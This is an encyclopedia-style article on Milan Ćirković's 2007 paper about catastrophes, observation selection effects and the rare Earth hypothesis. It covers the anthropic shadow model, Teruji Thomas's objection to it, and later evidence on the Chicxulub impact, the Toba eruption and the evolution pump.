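# Milan Ćirković's "Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem" (2007)

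## The rare Earth argument and Ćirković's objection

*Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) is a five-page paper by Milan M. Ćirković, an astronomer at the Astronomical Observatory of Belgrade. It concerns an argument that intelligent life is rare. According to this argument, Earth has had the right number and size of mass extinctions and other natural disasters to keep evolution moving without ending it. Most planets would have too many or too few for intelligent life to evolve. Ćirković does not deny that Earth's past looks like this, but he objects that intelligent observers on any planet would find such a past, whether such pasts are common or extremely rare in the Galaxy. Earth's record by itself therefore cannot show whether Earth is exceptional.

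Ćirković conceived the paper while staying at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre that studied threats to humanity's survival. He thanks its director, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, for discussions. Bostrom had published a book in 2002 on how the existence of observers biases evidence, and he and Ćirković were then editing a volume on global catastrophic risks. The *International Journal of Astrobiology* published the paper online on 28 September 2007.

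### The rare Earth hypothesis and the Goldilocks rule

The rare Earth hypothesis takes its name from *Rare Earth: Why Complex Life Is Uncommon in the Universe* (2000), by the palaeontologist Peter Ward and the astronomer Donald Brownlee, both of the University of Washington. They expect microbes to be widespread, since microbes thrive in some of Earth's harshest places, but animals to be rare. When the book came out, SpaceNews reported Ward's view that animals take a vast amount of time to evolve, that temperature and water supply must stay close to equilibrium throughout, and that few planets offer these conditions. Brownlee added that for 90 percent of Earth's age, life was "slime at the bottom of the ocean".

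Ward and Brownlee list many requirements for advanced life. The planet must orbit at a distance that keeps water liquid and have enough mass to hold an atmosphere and an ocean. It needs plate tectonics, which regulates the climate by cycling carbon dioxide, and a large moon to steady its tilt. A planet like Jupiter must orbit further out and deflect comets and asteroids. The whole system must lie in a part of the Galaxy with enough heavy elements to build planets, but away from the violent centre. The argument relies on multiplying the fractions of planets that meet each requirement. If one planet in ten meets each of ten independent requirements, one in ten billion meets them all. Ward and Brownlee did not compute a total, because several of the fractions were guesswork, and they acknowledged that they were reasoning from conditions on Earth, the only planet where advanced life is known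 to have arisen.

Specialists disagreed about *Rare Earth* from the start. Monica Grady of the Natural History Museum in London called it authoritative in her Times Higher Education review, *Goldilocks factor makes life unique* (2001). The atmospheric scientist James Kasting also reviewed it warmly, but thought that much of the same evidence could support the view that complex life is common. Lineweaver, in *How to Find a Habitable Planet*, a 2011 review of Kasting's own book, described *Rare Earth* as "contagious" and much of its material as misleading. The hypothesis has still held up better than some of the claims used to support it. Ramirez examined each factor in *A 20th Anniversary Review of Ward and Brownlee's 'Rare Earth'* (2020). Ward and Brownlee had estimated that 5 to 6 percent of stars have planets, but astronomers now believe that nearly all do. Astronomers have also found planets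 around double stars, where the book had doubted that they existed. Ramirez thought the argument about the Moon probably still holds. He concluded that complex life might well be rare, but that enough uncertainty remains to question this.

Most of the requirements have the same form, which Ćirković calls the Goldilocks rule. For any property that varies among habitable planets, a complex biosphere like Earth's will arise only where that property is between some minimum and some maximum.

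Applying the rule to catastrophes requires a reason for both a minimum and a maximum rate. The maximum is easy to justify. A high enough rate of impacts, supervolcanic eruptions or nearby stellar explosions would kill everything, and a somewhat lower rate would keep life microbial, because complex organisms die out more easily than simple ones.

The minimum is less obvious and rests on the idea of an evolution pump, in which mass extinctions empty ecological niches and new, more complex forms fill them. The physicist Cramer (1986) gave an early version in *The Pump of Evolution*, a column for the science fiction magazine *Analog*. He started from punctuated equilibrium, the theory that species change little for long periods and then a great deal in short crises. Crises that come too often wipe out promising species and leave the survivors no time to adapt before the next one. If crises are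 too rare, species settle so firmly into their niches that they die when displaced instead of changing. Cramer suggested that the ideal rate lies between these extremes, and that Earth's average of one large catastrophe every 20 to 30 million years is close to it. He concluded that only a very small fraction of life-bearing planets would have a suitable rate, and that we are probably the first intelligent species around.

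Cramer wrote that he had no evidence "whatsoever" for this except the silence of the sky and the existence of intelligent life on Earth. In effect, he took Earth's rate to be near the ideal because we live on Earth, a step Ćirković later questioned.

### The argument in four premises

Ćirković finds the catastrophe argument "plausible and even appealing", more so than some other rare Earth claims, because scientists had come to appreciate the role of mass extinctions only in the preceding quarter of a century. He reconstructs it as follows:

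1. Earth has a certain property, X.
2. X seems unlikely, in advance, among Earth-like planets.
3. Our emergence depended on X.
4. We are intelligent observers.

Therefore, intelligent observers are unlikely to emerge on other Earth-like planets.

Here X is "fine-tuned catastrophism", Ćirković's name for a history of catastrophes strong enough to drive evolution but not to end it. In other rare Earth arguments, X is a large moon or a planet like Jupiter.

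Critics have mostly disputed the premise that X is unlikely. One objection, made by Kipping (2025) in *Solar Hegemony*, is that we have no idea how rare or common each of Earth's peculiarities is, tempting as it is to require all of them of every inhabited planet. For instance, we cannot yet observe large moons around rocky planets.

A second objection is that *Rare Earth* reasoning usually treats the requirements as independent, as if one could be changed while the rest stayed fixed. *Numerical Testing of The Rare Earth Hypothesis using Monte Carlo Realisation Techniques* (2010) identifies this as the hypothesis's weakness, since without Jupiter, Earth as it is today might not have formed. Ćirković made the same point at more length in a later review, *Fermi's Paradox* (2009). He argues that asking what would have happened to Earth without Jupiter is close to self-contradictory, because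 Earth belongs to a system in which Jupiter is a major component. He also cites simulations by Jonathan Horner and Barrie Jones, who found that giant planets often increase the rate of impacts on the inner planets instead of reducing it. Earlier work had credited Jupiter with cutting impacts by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, and Ramirez regards the matter as highly uncertain. If the requirements tend to occur together, multiplying their separate fractions makes the combination seem less probable than it is, although the combination may still be rare.

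The catastrophe version adds a weak reason for thinking X unlikely. As Ćirković reports it, the rate of catastrophes on a typical terrestrial planet will be either higher or lower than Earth's, but that is true of any quantity that varies continuously. Whether X is unlikely depends on how wide the band of tolerable rates is compared with the spread of rates among planets. If the band is wide, most habitable planets fall inside it and Earth is ordinary. Earth's rate is a single value within the band, and we can't infer the band's edges or the spread from it.

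One can also deny that our emergence depended on X by arguing that evolution tends towards intelligence under a wide range of conditions and would have produced it without X. Ćirković notes that this approach had become unpopular because theists had misused it, though some secular writers, such as Robert Wright in *Nonzero* (2000), still took it.

### "At present epoch"

Ćirković sets these disputes aside and rewrites the premise about dependence as "Our emergence at present epoch is contingent on X". He gives two reasons for specifying the present epoch. It connects the argument with evolutionary processes that scientists can study, on Earth and in the Galaxy. It also shows that the argument is about *Homo sapiens*, though its proponents would like it to be about intelligence in general.

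With this change, the conclusion no longer follows from the premises. If some large catastrophe in Earth's past, such as the impact that ended the age of the dinosaurs, had been much weaker or had not happened, humans would not exist today. But some other lineage might have become intelligent, perhaps tens of millions of years earlier or later. To reach a conclusion about observers on other planets, a supporter of rare Earth needs the much stronger premise that any intelligent observers, at any time, depend on X. Earth's history cannot establish this premise because it contains only one case of intelligence arising.

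Ćirković calls it highly uncertain whether another form of intelligence could have emerged without the mass extinction, and thinks it quite unlikely that one would have emerged at about the same time. Shortly afterwards he calls it "obviously incorrect" to conclude that, without humans, no intelligent observers would have arisen by now. These statements fit together a little awkwardly, but they are compatible if other observers might have arisen well before us, or if he means only that the conclusion lacks support. The second reading is safer and is enough for his objection.

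The date also matters because a premise that refers to a particular time lets us ask how large a catastrophe at each point in the past is consistent with observers existing now. Life might recover from a disaster within a few hundred million years, but the same disaster last week would have left no observers today. Our existence therefore limits which catastrophes we can find in our past, but not which ones can happen in the future.

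### Observation selection effects

An observation selection effect is a skew in the evidence that comes from the conditions observers need to exist. If a conductor asks the passengers on a moving train whether they reached the platform in time, all of them will truthfully say yes, but their answers are useless for estimating how many people missed the train. Similarly, planets where catastrophes ended life, or where life stayed microbial, have nobody on them to compile a fossil record.

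The idea predates its name. In *On the First Anthropic Argument in Astrobiology*, written in 2003, Ćirković found it in a 1686 book by the French writer Bernard de Fontenelle. Fontenelle asked why comets move at steep angles to the plane in which the planets travel. He answered that if comets shared that plane, they would have collided with Earth often and destructively, and the inhabitants of planets could hardly have survived for long. Anyone alive to observe comets should therefore expect to see them on steeply inclined paths.

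When Ćirković used Fontenelle in 2003, he combined the selection effect with the rare Earth hypothesis. If bombardment makes complex life rare, observers will find themselves in one of the few quiet systems, which gives a rational, "albeit pessimistic", answer to why we have not encountered anyone else. In 2007, however, he stressed that the same effect operates if quiet systems are plentiful. Observers will find themselves in a tolerable place either way, so being in one does not help them decide whether such places are rare.

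This reasoning applies to both edges of the Goldilocks band. Any observers will find that no catastrophe in their past was bad enough to prevent their existence and, once their palaeontology is detailed enough, that the evolution pump was strong enough. Ćirković adds that this would remain true even if the average rate of catastrophes on habitable planets were well below the rate that scientists infer from Earth's record. Earth's inhabitants were therefore bound to find that it has X, and this finding doesn't support the claim that X is unlikely. For the upper edge, he also builds a small probability model with an "overconfidence parameter" that measures how far our survival leads us to underestimate the risk.

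Ćirković concludes that scientists cannot realistically assess how important catastrophes are in general for evolution on habitable planets as long as they have past records from only one planet. He also argues that it is a mistake to cite the fine-tuning of catastrophes in support of the rare Earth hypothesis, because the selection effect either erases or heavily skews any inference from those records.

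These conclusions concern only what the local record can support, so rare Earth could still be true. If astronomers established from other planetary systems that most Earth-like planets are bombarded far more heavily than Earth, the premise that X is unlikely would have independent support, and the objection from observation selection would not apply to it. Supporters of rare Earth would still have to show that intelligence anywhere depends on X.

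"Erased" is probably too strong as a general description of what a single inhabited planet can teach. *What to make of the Earth's curiously intermediate land fraction?* (2026) examines another Goldilocks property, the share of a planet's surface that is dry land, and whether our living on a planet with a nearly intermediate share is strong evidence that such planets favour the emergence of observers. Our one data point cannot distinguish with high confidence between simple models, in which the bias varies in proportion to land fraction. More extreme models are already in tension with our existence here, so one case can rule something out. The paper's conclusion about rare Earth is still close to Ćirković's, since the hypothesis survives but ocean coverage is no longer a statistically robust argument for it. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*,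 also name the sample of one and observer selection as the two obstacles to extrapolating from Earth. They try to handle both within ordinary probability theory, by conditioning on everything the reasoner knows while allowing that the evidence could have been different.

Ćirković thinks that agnosticism about Earth's typicality favours astrobiology and SETI, the search for extraterrestrial intelligence. If Earth's rocks cannot show whether Earth is typical, people who want to know will have to study other planetary systems. His example of what they can learn is observations of the dusty disc around the nearby star Tau Ceti. The case for SETI is weaker. Rare Earth had become, as he later put it in *Fermi's Paradox*, "a mainstay of SETI scepticism", so removing one of its arguments removes one reason not to search. It does not make success more likely, and whether a search is worth its cost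 also depends on other things. Ćirković himself acknowledges that scientists may yet have to revise the general frequency of catastrophes upward, in which case the universe is more hostile to life than it looks from Earth and very few biospheres escape extinction.

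## The probability model and the dispute over it

Ćirković supports his claim about the upper edge of the Goldilocks band with a small probability model, which he calls a toy model. It covers a single catastrophe, such as a supervolcanic eruption, that may or may not have happened during some past period. The dispute is over whether the model reveals a mistake in how people estimate risk. Nobody disputes the mathematics, which is simple.

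### The model

The model uses two probabilities. P is the probability that the catastrophe happened, before we take our own existence into account. Q is the probability that humans exist today if it did happen, either because they survived it or because it was too weak to prevent them from evolving. In the model, humans are certain to exist today if the catastrophe did not happen.

Suppose P is 0.5 and Q is 0.1, and imagine 200 copies of Earth. The catastrophe strikes 100 of them, and humans exist on 10 of those. Humans also exist on the 100 copies it misses. Of the 110 planets with humans, 10 have the catastrophe in their past. For someone who knows only that humans exist, the probability that the catastrophe happened is therefore 10/110, or 1/11, although it struck half of the planets.

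The general formula follows in the same way. Humans exist either without a catastrophe, which has probability 1 − P, or after surviving one, which has probability PQ. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives

P(catastrophe | we exist) = PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

This is never larger than P. Ćirković measures the gap by dividing P by it, and calls the result the overconfidence parameter, η:

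η = (1 − P + PQ) / Q

| P | Q | Probability given that we exist | η |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1/3 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 1/11 | 5.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 1/101 | 50.5 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 1/991 | 9.91 |

In the case with η = 5.5, Ćirković has in mind an eruption at least as large as that of Toba in Sumatra, with an even chance of happening once in a million years of human evolution. He calls these values quite conservative and the result a gross error in the risk estimate. For a rarer catastrophe with the same Q, η is higher but cannot exceed 1/Q, which is 10 here.

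By contrast, η grows without limit as the catastrophe becomes deadlier and Q approaches zero, because almost nobody survives to find the catastrophe in their past, however likely it was. If Q is zero, every observer will find a past free of such events. Ćirković concludes that the possibility of such events "completely destroys our confidence in predicting from past occurrences".

Ćirković attributes the gap to an asymmetry between past and future. A fatal eruption may be as likely in the future as it was in the past, but our existence rules out only a past one.

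Calling η a measure of overconfidence is problematic because calculating it requires knowing P, and anyone who knows P has no need to estimate it from the past. Ćirković takes η to be the factor by which people who do not know P will underestimate it if they rely on the record. The formula does not establish this further claim.

### The anthropic shadow

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, reused the model with the same formula and numbers, citing the 2007 paper. They also stated outright that, with P at 0.5 and Q at 0.1, "the actual probability of such an event is 5.5 times our initial estimate".

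The term "anthropic shadow" comes from a diagram that plots catastrophes by severity and date. The shadow covers those too severe and too recent to be compatible with our existence, such as the impact of an asteroid 100 kilometres across within the last million years. We would not exist to find its crater, so on this argument the absence of such a crater is not evidence that such impacts are improbable.

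They expect the bias to affect a hazard if it could have destroyed our species or its ancestors, if it is uncertain enough, and if estimates of its frequency come mostly from Earth. Evidence from beyond Earth reduces the bias. For example, we could not work out the likelihood of a collision with a black hole from Earth's history alone, but astronomers can estimate it from what they know of the Sun's neighbourhood.

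Their main example with Q = 0 is a collapse of the vacuum, a speculative event that would destroy the planet. In 1983 the physicists Piet Hut and Martin Rees argued that particle accelerators were very unlikely to set one off, because cosmic rays had been colliding at higher energies for billions of years and Earth and the Moon were still here. Ćirković and his co-authors answer that we would find Earth and the Moon intact however dangerous such collisions are. They accept a separate part of the argument, that any accelerator would produce far fewer risky collisions than nature does.

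The 2010 paper also extends the model to a series of disasters. On each of N occasions a disaster has probability α of happening, and each disaster has probability β of being lethal, so β plays the part of 1 − Q. The probability that observers exist and find k disasters in their past is

(N choose k) × α^k × (1 − α)^(N − k) × (1 − β)^k

Everything before the last factor is the standard formula for the probability of k heads in N tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability α. The last factor is the probability that none of the k disasters was lethal. Ćirković and colleagues first treat all values of α and β as equally probable, then calculate how probable each pair is given the number of disasters observers have counted. They expected simulations to show that the values of α and β among surviving worlds are strongly biased.

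This formula is a problem for the paper's conclusion. The survival factor, (1 − β)^k, does not contain α, so if we average over β, we should believe about α exactly what we would believe about a coin's chance of heads after k heads in N tosses. In the paper's example of two disasters on four occasions, the most probable value of α is one half, the same as the observed frequency. Once observers know k, they don't need to raise their estimate of α to account for having survived, which the paper does not mention.

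### Thomas's objection

*Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Thomas 2024), a working paper from the Global Priorities Institute at Oxford, develops this objection in full. Thomas imagines one person in each generation on Earth, with a chance P of a supervolcanic eruption before each generation and a chance Q that life survives each eruption. Jack, who lives in a late generation, knows Q and can see from the rocks how often eruptions have happened, but he doesn't know P. Thomas argues that Jack should expect P to be close to the observed frequency, just as he would expect a coin's chance of heads to be close to the frequency of heads in many tosses.

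The figure of 5.5 is the ratio of P to the frequency of past eruptions Jack should expect to find. If he knew that P was 1/2 and Q was 1/10, he should expect eruptions in only about 1/11 of past generations, because histories with few eruptions are the most likely to contain no fatal one. The model is correct about this. But Jack's actual problem is to infer P from the frequency, and finding a frequency of 1/11 doesn't imply that P is 1/2.

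It doesn't follow because Jack has two pieces of evidence. One is that life has survived for so long, which is much more likely if P is low. The other is the observed frequency, which, *given* that life has survived, suggests that P is higher than that frequency. Thomas shows that the two effects cancel, so Jack's estimate of P should equal the observed frequency. He accuses the supporters of the shadow of base-rate neglect, the mistake people make when they interpret a medical test result without considering how common the disease is.

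As an illustration, with numbers that are not Thomas's, suppose there have been 11 periods and one eruption, and Q is 0.1. Life survives all 11 periods with probability 0.0014 if P is 1/2 and 0.39 if P is 1/11, so survival favours 1/11 by about 280 to 1. Among histories in which life survives, exactly one eruption is about 3.9 times as likely if P is 1/2. Survival and the single eruption together therefore favour 1/11 by about 72 to 1. One head in 11 tosses would favour a coin with a 1/11 chance of heads over a fair coin by the same ratio.

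Thomas gives a more everyday version. A man tosses a coin to find out whether it is biased, and his dog, which gets excited by heads, barks at a known fraction of them. The dog never barks. If the man had not been watching the coin, the silence would be evidence that there were few heads. Once he has counted the heads, the silence gives him no further information about the coin.

Supporters of the shadow might say that the dog is irrelevant because the man would have existed whether or not it barked, whereas a fatal eruption would have prevented Jack from existing. Thomas answers with Jill, who lives on Mars at the same time as Jack and faces no risk of extinction. She studies Earth's record and finds the same frequency of eruptions, none of them fatal. She could have found a dead Earth, so the shadow doesn't apply to her, and she should estimate P from the frequency in the usual way. If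 Jack and Jill then share everything they know about both planets, the only difference left is that Jack knows he is Jack and Jill knows she is Jill. Whatever P is, their shared evidence leaves each of them with only two possibilities, being Jack or being Jill, so learning which is true cannot favour one value of P over another. Jack should therefore estimate P the same way Jill does.

He treats the extreme case, where every eruption is fatal, the same way. Jack will find no eruptions and should conclude that P is close to zero. This will probably be an underestimate, since P cannot be lower than zero, but so will an estimate of the chance of heads by someone who has seen a coin land tails a thousand times in a row.

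The step from the coin to Jill is the most contestable part of the argument, because eruptions affect how many people ever live and coin tosses normally don't. Some philosophers imagine at first not knowing which person in history they are. Learning that they are a particular person is then evidence for histories with fewer people, and so for early extinction. This is a version of the "doomsday argument". On this approach, someone's confidence in an eruption can match its known chance either before or after they learn who they are, but not both. Thomas holds that in ordinary circumstances it should match afterwards, and expects others to disagree.

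The shadow also matters for estimates based on how long humans have survived. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) infer from the survival of *Homo sapiens* for at least 200,000 years that the yearly probability of natural extinction is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 and probably below 1 in 87,000. They then test for observer selection with four models of how long a species takes to become able to study its own past. In the simplest model, where this ability arises by chance in a single step, the bounds change by less than a factor of two. If the risk were high, the few species that survived to become observers would have done so early, and would therefore see a short past. Survival becomes uninformative only if the process takes a fixed or nearly fixed time of about 200,000 years, which they consider implausible.

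Thomas objects that the adjusted calculation assumes humans survived long enough to become observers, although that survival is itself evidence of a low extinction rate. When he includes this evidence, even the fixed-time model gives the same estimates as before the adjustment.

### Ways to bring the bias back

The cancellation fails if survival does not count as evidence. One might argue that it doesn't, because nobody could observe their own non-existence, so we should treat our existence as guaranteed whatever the risk. The frequency would then be the only evidence, and it would support the higher value of P.

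This has odd consequences. If someone takes one of two unmarked pills, knowing that one is nearly always fatal and the other nearly always harmless, and is alive a year later, it would be strange to say they have learned nothing about which pill they took.

Rose (2024) posted *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, named after Thomas's paper, to start a discussion of the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum. People there had often taken the shadow for granted. One commenter, Trammell, gave an example in which the yearly risk of extinction is either 1/2 or 1/10, with even odds, and the world lasts two years at most. For someone alive in the second year, the probability of the higher risk falls from 50 percent to about 36 percent. The two best-known rules of anthropic reasoning agree on this figure. Under the self-sampling assumption, we reason as if we were a random draw from the observers in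 our world, while the self-indication assumption also favours worlds with more observers. The probability would stay at 50 percent only under a rule that first picks a year and then picks among the worlds where someone is still alive in that year. Trammell didn't think anyone endorsed such a rule.

The bias is more likely to return if there are many planets. Suppose that they all share the same unknown P. With enough planets, some will survive any number of periods even if P is high, so the existence of observers at a late period no longer suggests that P is low. Suppose also that Jack treats himself as a random draw from a reference class containing only observers who live at the same period of their planet's history as he does. Survival then no longer affects the calculation, and a frequency of 1/11 points to a P of about 1/2, which restores the full factor of 5.5.

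The result depends heavily on that reference class. If the class also includes observers at earlier periods, then finding oneself at a late period is again evidence of a low risk. The meaning of "the same period" on another planet is also unclear. It could be the time since the planet formed, since life began or since someone first used language, and the model gives no reason to prefer one of these.

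In the forum discussion, Lukas Finnveden worked out Trammell's case for two planets, using the self-sampling assumption and counting all observers. The probability of the higher risk came to 38.5 percent, compared with 35.7 percent under the self-indication assumption. Trammell replied that the difference came from the doomsday argument, not from a failure to learn from survival, and Finnveden found this convincing. They agreed that a reference class limited to one period would probably produce something that deserved to be called an anthropic shadow. Finnveden called such a class "kind of wild", and neither thought the 2010 paper had argued for it. The blogger Scott Alexander was more tolerant of odd assumptions about reference classes, which he regarded as unavoidable in anthropic reasoning.

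Another commenter, Will Howard, defended the bias and then changed his mind. In his version, a player repeatedly draws balls from a jar and dies if one is red. After an unknown number of draws, the survivors must choose between one more draw and a fixed 10 percent chance of death. The survivors have seen only green balls, so they all think red is rare and choose to draw, even when this is the worse option. Howard concluded that they should give little weight to what they had seen. Finnveden asked why Jack and Jill should decide differently if they had the same beliefs and wanted the same things. The next day, Howard wrote that Thomas was right, at least about this example. He had missed that survivors come mostly from games with few red balls, and that Bayes' theorem accounts for this exactly. He had also simulated the game and found that ordinary updating was the best strategy for Jack.

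Thomas's paper seems to have received no formal reply in 2025 or 2026. Burock (2025), in *The Anthropocentric Bias of Anthropic Reasoning*, makes the related, broader point that the reasoning behind corrections for observer selection applies to any entities subject to uncertain selection, not just observers. On Earth's own risk, Thomas has the stronger argument, because the bias returns only with a very particular reference class, and Ćirković and his co-authors did not defend one.

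### Earth's risk and other planets' histories

Ćirković (2007) makes two claims that are easy to confuse: that we underestimate the risk to Earth, and that we cannot treat our past as "truly typical for a terrestrial planet". Thomas objects to the first, but the case against the rare Earth hypothesis needs only the second.

The following example, which comes from none of these papers, distinguishes them. Suppose that half of all planets are dangerous, with a catastrophe probability of P = 0.5 in each period, and half are quiet, with P = 0.05. Life survives a catastrophe with probability 0.1 on either kind, and observers appear after ten periods. The probability that life survives one period is then 0.55 on a dangerous planet and 0.955 on a quiet one, which over ten periods gives about 0.25 percent and 63 percent. Out of 10,000 planets of each kind, about 25 dangerous ones and 6,310 quiet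 ones have observers, so about 99.6 percent of the surviving planets are quiet.

Nearly all of these observers would be right to think their own planet is safe. It has been quiet because its rate of catastrophes is low, and nothing in the example makes the future more dangerous than the past. They would be wrong only if they assumed their planet was typical, because the average P over all planets is 0.275, more than five times the rate on a quiet planet.

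Now suppose that nine planets in ten are dangerous. About 96.5 percent of the survivors are still quiet, so observers should expect a quiet geological record in either galaxy, and finding one hardly helps them decide which galaxy they live in. Their existence alone might help, because there are almost five times as many inhabited planets when only half are dangerous, and the self-indication assumption would favour that galaxy accordingly.

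The example supports Ćirković's conclusion that Earth's record is poor evidence about typical planets, without relying on the disputed reading of η. It does not refute the rare Earth hypothesis, because if nine planets in ten are dangerous, or 999 in 1,000, inhabited planets may be as rare as Ward and Brownlee suppose. The catastrophes in the example only do harm, so it also leaves out the evolution pump. If planets can be too quiet for intelligence to evolve, many quiet planets would also have no observers, and inhabited planets would be even rarer.

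## What Earth's own history can show

Ćirković draws his examples from the asteroid impact that ended the age of the dinosaurs and the eruption of the Toba supervolcano. Later research suggests that he underestimated how much the impact's effects depended on chance and greatly overestimated the harm Toba did to humans.

### The Chicxulub impact

The asteroid hit what is now Mexico's Yucatán Peninsula 66 million years ago, leaving a crater 180 to 200 kilometres across near the town of Chicxulub. About three-quarters of all species died out. Ćirković gives the asteroid's diameter as 10 to 20 kilometres and argues that only an impactor within a narrow range of sizes at that date could have led to humans. Small bodies hit Earth constantly without any known effect on evolution, while bodies hundreds of kilometres across repeatedly melted the whole crust early in Earth's history. He draws the suitable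 range as a thin strip on a schematic diagram but does not calculate its limits.

Later estimates of the asteroid's size fall at the lower end of his range or just below it. Fischer-Gödde, Tusch and colleagues identified the asteroid's general type from ruthenium in the rock layer that the impact left around the world (*Ruthenium isotopes show the Chicxulub impactor was a carbonaceous-type asteroid*). Williams (2026) reported that scientists had since narrowed this down to a rare kind of rock from the outer Solar System (*Researchers Narrow Down the Type of Meteorite that Killed the Dinosaurs*). These findings do not show that the dinosaurs would have survived the impact of another kind of asteroid.

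Where the asteroid hit may have mattered as much as its size. Kaiho and Oshima (2017), in *Site of asteroid impact changed the history of life on Earth*, estimated what the same asteroid, which they take to be about 9 kilometres wide, would have done elsewhere. In their account, the impact burned organic matter in the rocks and threw soot into the stratosphere, where it blocked sunlight for several years. They assume that a mass extinction requires global cooling of about 8 to 10 °C, which in their climate model takes roughly 350 million tonnes of soot in the stratosphere. Only rocks rich in hydrocarbons would have produced that much, and these lay under about 13 percent of Earth's surface. Soot from an impact on the 68 percent of the surface with the least organic matter would have cooled the planet by 4 °C at most, too little for a mass extinction.

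The figure of 13 percent depends on soot being the main killer, which is still in dispute. Many models give a large role to sulphur, which forms droplets that reflect sunlight. Rodiouchkina, Goderis and colleagues (2025), in *Reduced contribution of sulfur to the mass extinction*, used sulphur isotopes in sediments laid down at the time to estimate that the impact released 67 billion tonnes of sulphur, give or take 39 billion. Their method doesn't require assumptions about the asteroid's speed or angle. The estimate is about a fifth of the 325 billion tonnes in the leading simulation, which suggests a milder winter than in many models. This is compatible with Kaiho and Oshima's account, but also with one in which dust did most of the damage. Riddle (2026), in *Heat-trapping asteroid dust may have incinerated the dinosaurs within hours*, described a proposal that falling debris heated the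 atmosphere and fine dust trapped the heat. If that killed the dinosaurs, the hydrocarbons under the impact site mattered much less.

If Kaiho and Oshima are even roughly right, humans owe their existence to the impact's location as well as its size. This supports the premise that our emergence in the present epoch depended on Earth's particular catastrophes. It doesn't show that such catastrophes are rare on other planets, because 13 percent is the chance that a single impact causes a mass extinction, and a planet may suffer many impacts. Five such impacts would have an even chance of causing at least one mass extinction, and ten would have a 75 percent chance. The models also don't show what would have evolved if the asteroid had landed in the deep ocean.

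### The Toba eruption

The Toba supervolcano erupted about 74,000 years ago. Ćirković cites a hypothesis from the 1990s that the eruption cut the human population to about 1,000, but he calls it speculative. In 2010, he and his colleagues wrote that Toba "conceivably" had this effect, and described supervolcanism as perhaps the only existential catastrophe that had almost happened.

Evidence from Africa has since made this unlikely. In 2013, Christine Lane and colleagues identified Toba's ash in sediment from Lake Malawi and found no sign of a volcanic winter in East Africa. In 2018, Eugene Smith and colleagues reported glass from the eruption at two sites on the South African coast, where people had lived through it without apparent difficulty. In 2024, John Kappelman and colleagues described a site in Ethiopia where people adapted to drier conditions around the time of the eruption by eating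 more fish. Climate models still allow for severe cooling in some regions. Genetic studies indicate that the ancestors of people outside Africa were once few, but this would have happened without an eruption if only small groups left Africa.

Ćirković argued that even if the hypothesis failed, the correlation between supervolcanic eruptions and mass extinctions would show that such eruptions matter for evolution. This argument treats two kinds of volcanism as one. The eruptions most closely associated with mass extinctions, such as those in Siberia at the end of the Permian period, were floods of lava that continued for hundreds of thousands of years. Toba was a single explosive eruption, and the effects of one kind are poor evidence about the other.

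The probability model's formula holds for any catastrophe and any chance of survival, so it does not depend on Toba. The example affects only the estimated size of the supposed bias. Ćirković's overconfidence parameter of 5.5 assumes a 10 percent chance of survival. If the chance is really 90 percent, the parameter is about 1.06 and there is almost no bias to correct.

Archaeological evidence can help to choose between these figures, even though only survivors can study it. Their ancestors must have lived through every past eruption, but the eruptions could have affected them severely or hardly at all. If eruptions of this size usually killed everyone, most survivors should find evidence of a narrow escape.

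### Craters on Earth and the Moon

The record of impacts is longer. Ćirković and colleagues plotted the size of Earth's known craters against their age, using 2010 data from the Earth Impact Database. Almost no craters on the plot are both large and recent, and Chicxulub is the only clear exception. They suggest that this gap may illustrate the anthropic shadow.

Rarity explains much of the gap without any selection effect, because large impacts are less common than small ones and recent periods are short. Suppose craters above a certain size form once every 100 million years on average. The chance of finding one from the last million years is about 1 percent, even if no impact could harm the observer. Any plot of rare events against age will tend to have an empty corner like this. Selection can explain only the absence of impacts that would have prevented our existence, and many of the craters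 that would fall in the gap probably come from impacts too small to do that.

Erosion, by contrast, removes old craters more than recent ones, and small craters more easily than large ones, so it cannot explain why large recent craters are missing. But it does make the early record unreliable. *The depletion of the asteroid belt and the impact history of the Earth* (2025) describes how erosion and plate tectonics have erased the oldest impact structures. Some of these impacts also left a layer of small beads, which formed when vaporised rock condensed into droplets and fell. Geologists can estimate the size of the impacting body from that layer even when the crater is gone.

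The Moon provides a better check because it has passed through the same part of the Solar System as Earth, its surface erodes far more slowly, and human existence does not depend on which asteroids hit it. If Earth had merely been lucky, the Moon should have more large recent craters than expected from Earth's record, after allowing for the Moon's smaller size.

Ćirković and colleagues thought this comparison was not yet practical. Scientists could not date a large set of lunar craters precisely, and they believed most of the largest ones came from the Late Heavy Bombardment, a proposed burst of impacts about 4 billion years ago. Counting craters by size requires no dates, but it gives only the average impact rate and would miss changes over time. The Moon also has about a thirteenth of Earth's surface area, so it receives far fewer of the very large impacts that matter most here.

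Astronomers can also look for the asteroids themselves. Ćirković and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that direct searches had become more important than craters for estimating the present danger, though craters might still reveal a population of dark objects that telescopes had missed. *Predictions of Imminent Earth Impactors Discovered by LSST* (2026) estimates that the sky survey at the Rubin Observatory in Chile will find one or two objects a metre or more across each year shortly before they hit Earth. Together with other surveys, this could soon be enough to measure how the impact rate of metre-sized bodies varies with their size. Bodies 10 kilometres across are too rare to count this way, so their impact rate has to be estimated from their number and orbits.

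These checks are mainly relevant to the risk to Earth, and Thomas argues that the historical record is already a reliable guide to that risk. Even a perfect lunar record would give the impact rate for only one planetary system, so it could not show how common quiet systems are.

### The evolution pump

The rare Earth argument also relies on the evolution pump, an effect that Ćirković calls "extraordinarily hard to quantify".

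In 2020, Jennifer Hoyal Cuthill, Nicholas Guttenberg and Graham Budd used machine learning to analyse which fossil species had lived at the same time over the last half-billion years. If mass extinctions were the main driver of new diversity, the largest bursts of new species should follow the largest extinctions. They found that the two rarely coincided. This is evidence against the idea that mass extinctions generally drive diversity, but particular extinctions may still have mattered a great deal, as the loss of the dinosaurs probably did for mammals.

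Recovery times are another difficulty. Ćirković and colleagues cite preliminary results that life takes tens of millions of years to recover from a mass extinction. Cramer's proposed ideal was one large catastrophe every 20 to 30 million years. If each took that long to recover from, the next would often arrive before life had recovered. The pump could work at that rate only if most catastrophes were milder.

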